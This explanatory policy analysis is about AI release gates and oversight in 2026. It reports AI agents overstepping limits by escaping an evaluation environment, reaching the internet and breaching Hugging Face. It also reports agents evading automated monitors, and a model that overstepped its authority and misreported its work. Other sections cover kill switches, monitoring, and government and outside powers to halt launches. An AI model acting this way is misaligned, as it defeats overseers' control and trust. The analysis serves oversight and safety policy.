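By the end of June, two groups of employees had seen the agents communicating. Yet OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. They treated the problem as a software weakness and fixed it. If they had known that agents had been looking for ways out since May, they would have had reason to ask whether the agents would keep looking. The agents found another way out on 8 July, a day after testing resumed.

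It is also unclear who had the authority to stop the evaluation. OpenAI has published the advice that on-call staff gave on 27 June, but has not named the person who could have rejected it. Responders took the shared service offline on 5 July, so they had some practical power to interrupt the agents. Either research leaders or the chief executive could presumably have kept the evaluation switched off two days later. The board's Safety and Security Committee could perhaps have intervened too, if anyone had told it about the earlier problems. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on "who can stop a run or approve restarting it", which suggests that the old rules were ambiguous.

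The on-call staff had a difficult judgement to make, because an agent in a hacking test is supposed to do things that look suspicious, and stopping the test would have deprived the company of results it wanted. But stopping risked much less than continuing. A stop in June might have delayed one set of tests. After the attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

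Stopping the evaluation in June would not have been enough by itself. The model that drove most of the attack had trained while agents were already communicating and reaching the internet without permission, and OpenAI later found that such behaviour had increased during one of its training runs. Restarting the same model with only the known weaknesses fixed could have ended the same way. The decision to resume on 7 July therefore needed at least as much scrutiny as the decision not to stop on 27 June, and that scrutiny needed to explain why the agents had behaved that way.

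OpenAI published two accounts of the missed warnings on the same day, and they differ slightly in tone. The company writes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the accompanying post that they "should have".

### Why one gate at public release comes too late

A gate at public release would not have stopped the attack, because the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. European Union law has the same gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the EU's duties to report serious incidents and secure a model begin only once the model is on the market.

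The attack also began during the kind of testing that release gates depend on. Reviewers need to know how well a model can hack before they decide which safeguards it needs, and testers find out by letting it try with some safeguards removed. A dangerous test therefore needs its own approval beforehand, covering how the testers will contain the model, who will watch it and who can end the test.

A review of the ExploitGym tasks might have found one cause of the incident in advance. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those may have had no solution. The unsolved tasks were 22 per cent of the total but, according to OpenAI, 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. A reviewer could have asked the testers to remove the impossible tasks or give the agents an acceptable way to stop trying.

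Use by a company's own staff also needs a separate gate, and an approval at that gate should remain open to change. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave some staff a model built for long tasks, which then failed in ways that the tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring and restored access on a limited basis. The small internal rollout worked as a further test because somebody was watching and was willing to stop it.

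Gates before further training, dangerous tests, internal use and public release would cover most of a model's development and use. A developer could vary the scrutiny at each gate with the model's abilities and the tools and systems it can access, because fully reviewing every small experiment would slow research with little benefit. A weak model with no tools might need only an automatic check, while a model with strong hacking skills and access to other computers would need a person's approval.

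### What OpenAI has changed

OpenAI says it paused its frontier models immediately after the incident in research jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access. Staff then examined each type of job before letting it resume. For Astra, OpenAI also introduced "a mandatory alignment-evaluation gate before broader internal deployment", which tests whether the model behaves as intended before more employees get it. The November policy described earlier goes further, with a review before each new stage. A mandatory evaluation only ensures that the test happens, so the gate's strength depends on whether a poor result blocks the broader deployment.

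OpenAI also argues, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a written argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use, but OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". By November it required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. It may have made fast progress in six weeks, or it may accept a simpler document under the same name. Readers would need to see some of these documents, and know who approves them, to tell which.

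#### Detecting a problem in time

Before July, OpenAI used AI models to read its models' written reasoning and actions and flag bad behaviour. But OpenAI admits that these monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". It now requires them in all reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and in any use of Astra with tools.

OpenAI has published some encouraging detection times. According to Business Today, it replayed the records of the July incident through its new system and found that the system would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. In September, a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

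The September case is better evidence than the replay, because OpenAI didn't know in advance what it was looking for. The replay tested the system on an attack that OpenAI had already studied in detail and had used to make its monitors better at spotting that sort of behaviour. A new kind of attack might be harder to detect.

An alert also has to lead to a decision. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that an activity stops immediately if staff can't clear an alert within 30 minutes. OpenAI says only that the teams are "expected to pause" it. In August the company was still building a system to end evaluations automatically when nobody responds.

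False alarms could weaken that expectation. Suppose 10 of 100,000 research jobs are dangerous, and the monitors flag nine of them along with one in every thousand harmless jobs. Staff would receive about 109 alerts, only nine of them real. People who have cleared a hundred false alarms may look less carefully at the next alert, as the on-call staff might have done in June. OpenAI can reduce this risk by improving the monitors and by making pauses disrupt work so little that staff don't mind an unnecessary one.

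#### Stopping a job: Control Room

On 9 November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a system for stopping research jobs. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) explains how it works:

1. A researcher's job registers with Control Room and receives an identification number linked to an approved safety case.
2. The job includes that number whenever it asks a model to produce something.
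3. The software running the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission.
4. If a person or a monitor has ordered a stop, Control Room refuses permission and the model produces nothing more for that job.

The process takes up to 35 seconds after the order because the system briefly stores recent permissions to handle the number of requests. OpenAI says it is trying to eliminate the delay.

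The check sits outside the researchers' own code. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that this code varies between teams and changes often, so OpenAI considered it a poor place for a critical protection. The job can keep running after a stop, but it can't get any more output from the model. A launch pipeline needs the same separation because the people who want the work to continue shouldn't control the software that stops it.

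Control Room is also default-closed, so if it breaks down, it refuses every request until it recovers. The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* says that this already applied to research on frontier models and would cover other research within days. It adds that OpenAI continually checks for models running outside the system. These checks matter because Control Room can't stop a job that was never submitted for approval.

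If everyone meets the company's targets, the slowest path from a serious warning to a halt takes about an hour: 30 minutes to issue the alert, 30 minutes for staff to rule out a false alarm, and 35 seconds to cut off the model. That would have been quick enough in July, when the agents took more than a day to get from their test environment into Hugging Face. It might not be quick enough for a faster model, which is a good reason to let monitors order a stop themselves in the most serious cases.

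Control Room covers research, so it isn't a release gate. OpenAI uses other systems to take down models that customers use. But it could use the same design for a release gate by setting its public servers to run only models that have the reviewers' approval. The company would still have to decide who may give and cancel that approval. As far as is known, OpenAI hasn't said who can restart a stopped research job, which was the decision that mattered most on 7 July.

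OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and did so on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider. Staff can verify that internet access has been removed, but the same management that wants training to resume decides whether it is confident enough. A list of required safeguards, agreed before the pause began, would have given reviewers a firmer standard to enforce.

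### What outsiders have checked

Most of what the public knows about these changes comes from OpenAI. Press reports of the June decision add little independent support. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), for example, bases its account on the company's technical report. The table separates the main claims from the outside evidence for them.

| OpenAI's claim | Known outside evidence |
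|---|---|
| Its agents coordinated an attack on Hugging Face in July | METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, investigated the agents' behaviour; Hugging Face had found signs of the same activity |
| Staff decided in June that the evaluation could continue | None on how or why they decided |
| The new monitors would have given more than 30 hours' warning | No known independent replay |
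| A person was reviewing the September alert within 18 minutes | No known independent check |
| Control Room stops a job within 35 seconds | No independent test results |

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the outside investigation by METR and Redwood produced 91 pages, but that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. The warnings in May and June came before that period, so the researchers could say much more about what the agents did than about why employees hadn't stopped them.

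They found, according to The Next Web, that the agents evaded automated security checks at both companies but made less effort to avoid people. OpenAI's new safeguards rely on automated monitors to decide which cases people see, so people may never learn of an agent that fools the monitors. Outside testers could measure this risk by having models try to hide misbehaviour from the system, and the groups OpenAI has since invited to assess its monitoring may be able to do so.

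CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI hasn't disclosed how often it has used Control Room to end a job or how many of those stops followed false alerts. Those counts are the most useful missing figures about the system. Many stops, including some that later proved unnecessary, would be good evidence that staff feel free to use it.

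## Powers to stop a launch held outside the company

AI developers do not need approval from any public authority in the United States or the European Union before launching a model. Once a model is on sale, several authorities can fine the developer or demand that it withdraw the model. The most drastic intervention so far came in June 2026, when a US Commerce Department order on foreign access led Anthropic to take its new model, Claude Fable 5, offline for everyone three days after launch.

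| Outside body | What it can do | When | On what evidence | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Demand changes or withdrawal, and impose fines | Mainly after a model reaches the EU market | Company documents, its own tests, alerts from independent scientists | None |
| California's attorney general | Seek fines under the state's AI law, SB 53 | After a breach | The company's published rules, reports and conduct | No fine |
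| New York | Seek fines under its RAISE Act | After a breach, from January 2027 | Much the same | Not yet in force |
| US Commerce Department | Require a licence before foreigners get access | At any time, without warning | Its own view of the security risk | Once, against Anthropic |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing centre | Test models and advise | Before launch, if the developer agrees | Test results | Tests under voluntary agreements |
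| Assessors working inside OpenAI | Investigate and publish | During training and internal use | What OpenAI lets them see | Agreements signed in November |

The conditions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware set in 2025 also let them defend the powers of OpenAI's board committee, but don't let them refuse a launch themselves.

### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

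The Commission can start by demanding documents. If those don't settle whether the developer is complying, or if a panel of independent scientists warns of a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can then tell the developer to comply with the Act, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

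A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to comply. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise not to go ahead with a model unless they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and to send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model around the time of launch. They judge the risks by criteria they wrote themselves, and the office doesn't have to approve the report before launch. The code therefore works as a documenting gate for the Commission, although a poor report could give the Commission a reason to investigate.

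A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million, which is enough to influence a launch decision. Withdrawal is a slower remedy because the Commission has to gather evidence while customers keep using the model. A recall also can't retrieve weights that have already been published.

### State laws that enforce a company's own promises

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report when they launch a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. An essay in Just Security calls the law's definition of catastrophe (50 deaths or more than a billion dollars in damage) reasonable, but criticizes the law for requiring companies only to report how they reduce such risks, "not to halt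 deployment".

Under this law, each company largely sets its own standard. A developer can break the law by launching a dangerous model if it promised to block such launches, but is less likely to if it promised only to consider the matter. The law could therefore encourage vague frameworks, though a company that weakens its promises has to do so in public.

The first well-known dispute under SB 53 was over vague wording. In February 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as High for cyber capabilities. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore the law. The framework called for safeguards against misalignment before wide internal use of a model rated High for cyber, and the group said OpenAI had not put them in place.

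OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards for models that combined High cyber capabilities with the ability to work independently over long periods. It said it did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had shown that ability and was confident it had complied with the law. The critics replied that the text contained no such condition. Depending on whose reading is right, OpenAI either wrote its rule badly or launched a model that its own rules should have held back. No court is known to have ruled on the dispute, and the model stayed on sale throughout.

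Even a successful case might have cost OpenAI little. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year earns $1 million in about 26 minutes, so the fine matters mainly for the publicity and for what might come out in a lawsuit. Bonta's November suit over the Hugging Face attack could have more effect on later launches, because he is seeking an injunction as well as penalties. If the state persuades a judge to grant it, the injunction could in principle restrict what OpenAI does next. Bonta called the attack one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

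The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a standard that companies had not written. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law much closer to California's. The final version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to publish and follow their safety frameworks and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. Developers can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

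Illinois passed a third law, SB 315, which adds outside audits. An auditor can discover that a company isn't following its framework, which a regulator reading the company's own reports might miss. But requiring audits doesn't by itself stop a launch.

### Federal testing without a veto

In early May 2026, The New York Times reported that the Trump administration was considering a review of new models before release. The government already tested some models through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI had voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and now added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objected that reviewing a model "without consequence" isn't meaningful oversight.

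Even a review without a veto proved hard to adopt. The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls* describes a draft executive order under which companies could submit models to federal agencies up to 90 days before release. The draft ruled out compulsory licences. Trump cancelled the order's signing ceremony hours beforehand, after calls from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, his former AI adviser. Sacks feared that the voluntary system could become mandatory in practice and that later administrations could abuse it. An OpenAI lobbyist broadly supported the order, while other firms wanted to cut the 90 days to 14.

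Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, noted that the text was nearly identical to a draft leaked in May. The lobbying firm BGR Group, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), identified two differences. The signed order shortened the review period to 30 days and added the commerce secretary to the officials whom the agencies must consult.

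Under the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The order doesn't specify what should happen if the government finds something alarming, and it states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

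The length of the review matters less than the argument over it suggested. Testers looking for the one-in-1,000 fault in the earlier example would have a 75 per cent chance of seeing it within 14 days, 95 per cent within 30, and almost 100 per cent within 90. The last 60 days would mostly give the developer time to fix what the testers had found, which is of little use if nobody can require the developer to fix it.

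*The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that officials met Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 3 and 4 August to review the finished framework. Making the tests compulsory wouldn't necessarily give the government a veto. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposal for mandatory CAISI evaluations because CAISI could not block a launch, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. If CAISI lacked the staff to finish on time, models could launch without a completed evaluation.

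### Who took Claude Fable 5 offline

The Commerce Department restricted who could use Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic then switched it off for everyone. Anthropic describes the sequence in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). On 9 June, it launched Fable 5 for general use. It also launched Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of trusted partners working on cyber defence. On 12 June, the government barred foreign nationals from both models, whether inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for all of them. Sources told Axios that the company had 90 minutes to act (*Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, 2026).

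The order was a private letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before any export or transfer of the models, including to foreigners on its own staff. The restriction therefore covered some internal use as well as sales.

Those involved give different reasons for the decision. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. Anthropic says the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and prompted it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code exploiting one. Axios' sources say Amazon took its concerns to US officials. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's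 export bureau, told Congress in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026).

These accounts can all be true, since Amazon's report could have prompted the evaluation. The evaluation isn't known to be public, so outsiders can't tell how much new danger officials thought the bypass had created. Anthropic says the danger was small. It found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it named the models, so others can check. It also says that researchers at CAISI, which is part of the department that restricted the model, judged both the original and the improved safeguards extremely strong.

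Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but the filter also refuses more harmless programming requests. On 26 June, the department let listed organisations use Mythos 5 again. According to the letter, Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users (statement in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned the next day.

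This refusal was binding by the working test for company gates. Anthropic's management disagreed with the order and wanted the model on sale, but it went offline and stayed offline until the government relented. None of the internal refusals described earlier offers such clear evidence of binding authority. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, no government had ever before caused a developer to withdraw a model from the general public.

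The legal basis was much less secure than the effect. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence users from particular countries but applied it to foreigners of every nationality. Export law also covers the "release" of technology to a foreigner, but someone who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer, not the weights or the source code, and the department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories can train their own models on large numbers of answers, a technique called distillation. The essay argues that this reply would probably fail, because the same rules exempt compiled software even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

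A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June. The government withdrew the controls a week later, so a court may never decide the main question. Congressman Sam Liccardo had already written to Lutnick that the order appeared to be a "significant new application" of export powers (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)).

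Export controls are also poorly suited to stopping a launch. They shut Fable 5 down completely only because Anthropic couldn't tell foreigners from Americans. A developer that verified its customers' nationality could have kept serving Americans, however dangerous the model was. But the department doesn't have to wait for a launch to send such a letter, and one sent the week before would come close to a veto.

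That possibility changes the voluntary process. Trump's order, issued ten days before the letter, had disclaimed compulsory licensing, but the disclaimer applied to only one section, and the order left every agency's existing powers intact. When a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. The voluntary system had partly become mandatory in practice, as Sacks had feared, through a law that neither draft of the order mentioned as a means of control.

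### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and deployment, assign an internal team to check that the monitoring works, and bring in an outside auditor or evaluator to check it independently. An independent committee of directors must receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* also quotes the accord's acknowledgment that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

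The committee must see that problems get fixed, which could lead it to delay a launch, but only if the company's own rules give it that authority. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the government appoints no common auditor and the companies haven't agreed on a single way of testing. A company can therefore choose its auditor and much of what the auditor examines, as OpenAI's first agreements show.

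### The assessors inside OpenAI

In September, Sam Altman promised to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, outside researchers who work inside a company with access similar to its employees'. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. OpenAI, quoted by ITPro, linked the assessments to its commitments under the Accord.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
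|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets priorities within that run; a second study of monitoring awaits agreement |
| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | Six weeks; no public results about models that only OpenAI's staff use |
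| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

Apollo's publication rights are the best documented. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't request removals just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation with an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this freedom to describe its restrictions an essential part of the agreement.

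The right to describe restrictions is valuable because readers of Apollo's report can see where its evidence ran out, whereas a company's own report can leave a subject out. The right doesn't help with problems that Apollo has no reason to look for, and OpenAI influences which staff the assessors meet. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases the company also approves the members of the research teams.

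Several safety researchers said that these terms fell short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told NPR that nobody had access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees at all. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts it without prior approval. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack until the company fired him, called the September pledge "an awkward overpromise". Both criticisms appear in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

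OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Some caution is reasonable, because people with full access to a frontier developer's systems could leak its weights or its customers' data. But Altman's pledge did not include those limits. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the four groups as credible partners but called the access "nothing like employee level". He pointed out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

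That gap matters for release gates because an outsider with access to internal messages could find out whether a panel had objected to a launch and what happened next. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes only a review of alignment tests. OpenAI and Transluce intend to begin a further study of about eight weeks in early 2027. That study would come closer to covering release decisions, because OpenAI would explain how test results inform them.

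Short visits also limit what assessors can find. Mother Jones reports that the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total and had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a person's. Four months is a big improvement, provided the assessment's scope is wide enough to make use of the time.

None of the four groups is known to have the power to stop a training run or a launch, and neither are the evaluators that Anthropic has begun working with (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Their influence depends on others, such as OpenAI's board committee, a regulator or the public, reading their findings.

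### Amodei's proposal for a government veto

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the government to have the power to stop a launch, which outside assessors lack. In June he proposed rules modelled on aviation, with compulsory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Officials could block or reverse a deployment if outside assessments found an unacceptable risk. Two days after that report, the Commerce Department stopped Anthropic's newest models, though no such assessment had been made public. Anthropic said it still wanted the government to have the power to block models, but under a law that was "transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts".

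His essay of 30 November goes further, proposing five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a link between the pace of development and progress on safety. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), government agencies or licensed outside testers would carry out the tests. Officials could block the training or use of a model whose capabilities had passed set limits without matching progress in its safeguards.

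The risk assessments would cover training and internal use as well as release, which would address the gap in public-release gates that the Hugging Face attack exposed. Former OpenAI director Helen Toner made a similar argument to Axios in June. She said that anything a company must do before a release comes under pressure to happen quickly, and suggested assessing each developer's most capable models regularly instead, perhaps every quarter.

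Amodei also wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to help build its successors. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait. The rule would block this use by default, without anyone having to prove that the model was dangerous. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself, with an exemption for safety research. It has also delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January to better protect the weights and improve the model's alignment.

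These voluntary steps show that Anthropic will accept some of the burden of what it proposes. They don't test the veto, because Anthropic's management chose them and can end them. Amodei has made a similar point about the Accord. He welcomed it but, according to InfoCom, also argued that one company backing out of its voluntary promises could be enough to endanger the public.

The veto's independence would depend partly on whether agencies or licensed testers held it. If developers could choose and pay their testers, those testers would have some of the same reasons to be lenient as Boeing's authorised employees. Amodei would also leave companies liable for harm even when they had followed the rules. Passing a test would then not be a complete defence, so a developer would still have a reason to stop a model whose dangers the testers had missed.

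### Could officials misuse the power?

The entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam called Amodei's essay the smartest version of a very dangerous idea. He said Amodei explains at length how to control AI but not how to control the officials who would have the power to switch it off. Sacks had warned in May that later administrations could abuse even a voluntary system.

Recent events support this worry. In February 2026, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company declined to supply a model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. *Fable's Return and Fallout* notes that the Defense Department and its partners could then no longer use Anthropic's products. An administration willing to apply that label might also use a veto over launches to punish a company or extract concessions. The Fable 5 letter was secret at first, and Kessler confirmed that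 other departments had not formally reviewed it.

But the government acted in both cases without the law that Amodei proposes. Without it, officials would keep their existing powers, which they can use with little explanation. A law could narrow that discretion by requiring published thresholds, written reasons and a quick appeal to a court. It would also make a refusal to allow a launch easier to defend, because the grounds would be on record. This reply is strongest if Congress also limits the use of export letters, since officials could otherwise choose whichever route had fewer safeguards.

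### Would it protect the largest companies?

Le Pogam also argued that rules aimed at companies with large legal teams would let those companies write them and shut out competitors. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* makes a similar argument, and Sacks has mocked Amodei's approach as a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. Anthropic became a public company in November, so its shareholders would benefit from any rule that kept rivals out.

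Kahn (2026) replies in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* that many industries thrive under safety regulation. That shows an industry can grow under regulation, but not that new companies can still enter it. A better answer is that a waiting period for models that advance the frontier would mostly delay the leading companies, and wouldn't apply to a smaller company training an ordinary model. The rules are more likely to protect incumbents if Congress sets the thresholds low, or leaves them fixed while ordinary models catch up.

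### Would the United States lose ground to China?

Trump has argued that heavy regulation would slow American developers and let China catch up. Amodei himself puts the American lead at rarely more than six to twelve months. A wait of 60 to 90 days is between a sixth and a half of that lead, and it would apply to each new generation of models. The actual loss should be smaller, because during the wait the developer could still sell the model and keep using older models to improve its successors.

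Amodei's answer is to lengthen the lead by blocking sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stopping Chinese users from renting American data centres remotely, and protecting models against theft and distillation. His case for a veto depends partly on whether those controls work. If they don't, each delay gives up more of the lead, though a delay that prevents a catastrophe could still be worth it.

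### Does the government know enough?

How well a veto works depends on the judgement of whoever holds it, as the earlier comparison of well-informed and poorly informed principals showed. Hatheway reports that the private sector owns nearly 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power and recruits nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs, at salaries that universities can't match. Kessler told Congress that CAISI assesses models and that his own bureau, which issued the Fable 5 letter, doesn't.

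The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers and suggests that government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. With so few developers, a few dozen well-paid specialists might be enough to examine the most capable models, even if they couldn't review every product. Licensed testers could add staff quickly, but they would compete with the developers for the same experts.

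Under a default-closed rule, which blocks a launch until the regulator approves it, a shortage of staff would delay safe models, and developers would press Congress to hire more testers or repeal the law. The rule would at least give powerful companies a reason to want a competent regulator.

### Prospects in Congress

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. Some of his critics think he asks for too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Their approach would prohibit every launch of such a system, so officials wouldn't review launches case by case.

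The politics of AI regulation may be shifting. *‘Beyond our control’*, in The Business Times, reports that hours after Amodei published his essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that there should be limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that their leaders have joined calls for legislation. Any bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

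## How to test whether a gate binds

When a company holds back a model for safety reasons, outsiders usually can't tell whether its release gate forced the decision, because the chief executive may have wanted to wait anyway. A gate whose reviewers have never refused a launch is equally hard to judge, because they may lack the power to stop one or may have seen only launches that deserved approval.

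Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a company's gate is strong. At a strong gate, 90 per cent of refusals hold when the chief executive objects, and at a weak one only 10 per cent do. If the reviewers refuse a launch and the chief executive agrees, the launch stops at either kind of gate, so the outsider's estimate should stay at 30 per cent. If the chief executive objects and the refusal holds, the estimate should rise to 79 per cent.

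Outsiders usually hear about a halt without knowing whether the chief executive wanted it. If chief executives agree with four out of five refusals, a refused launch is halted 98 per cent of the time at a strong gate and 82 per cent of the time at a weak one. News of a halt then raises an outsider's estimate of the chance that the gate is strong only from 30 to 34 per cent.

A record without refusals reveals more about a gate when more of the launches deserved to be refused. If 2 per cent of launches are unsound and reviewers refuse all of them, 20 launches in a row still have a 67 per cent chance of passing. If 10 per cent are unsound, the chance falls to 12 per cent. An unbroken run of approvals should therefore worry people more as models become more dangerous.

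### Five models held back in 2026

The table covers five models that four developers held back. It lists who announced each decision separately from who made it, since a spokesperson can announce someone else's decision.

| Model | What the company held back | Who announced it | Who decided | Stated reason | Commercial cost | Senior opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | The whole release, planned for October | OpenAI, with a statement from Saachi Jain | Not known | It overstepped its authority and misreported its work | A missed October launch; newer models were out by late November | None known |
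| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | General access; selected partners could use it | Anthropic | Not known | Cyber safeguards weren't ready | Part of a lead of several months, by Amodei's estimate | None known |
| Gemini 4 Argon (September) | Access for most customers at first | Google | Not known | Unclear | Not known | None known |
| Meta's Muse model (disclosed in September) | The launch date | Mark Zuckerberg | Not known | Safety and security concerns | Not known | None known |
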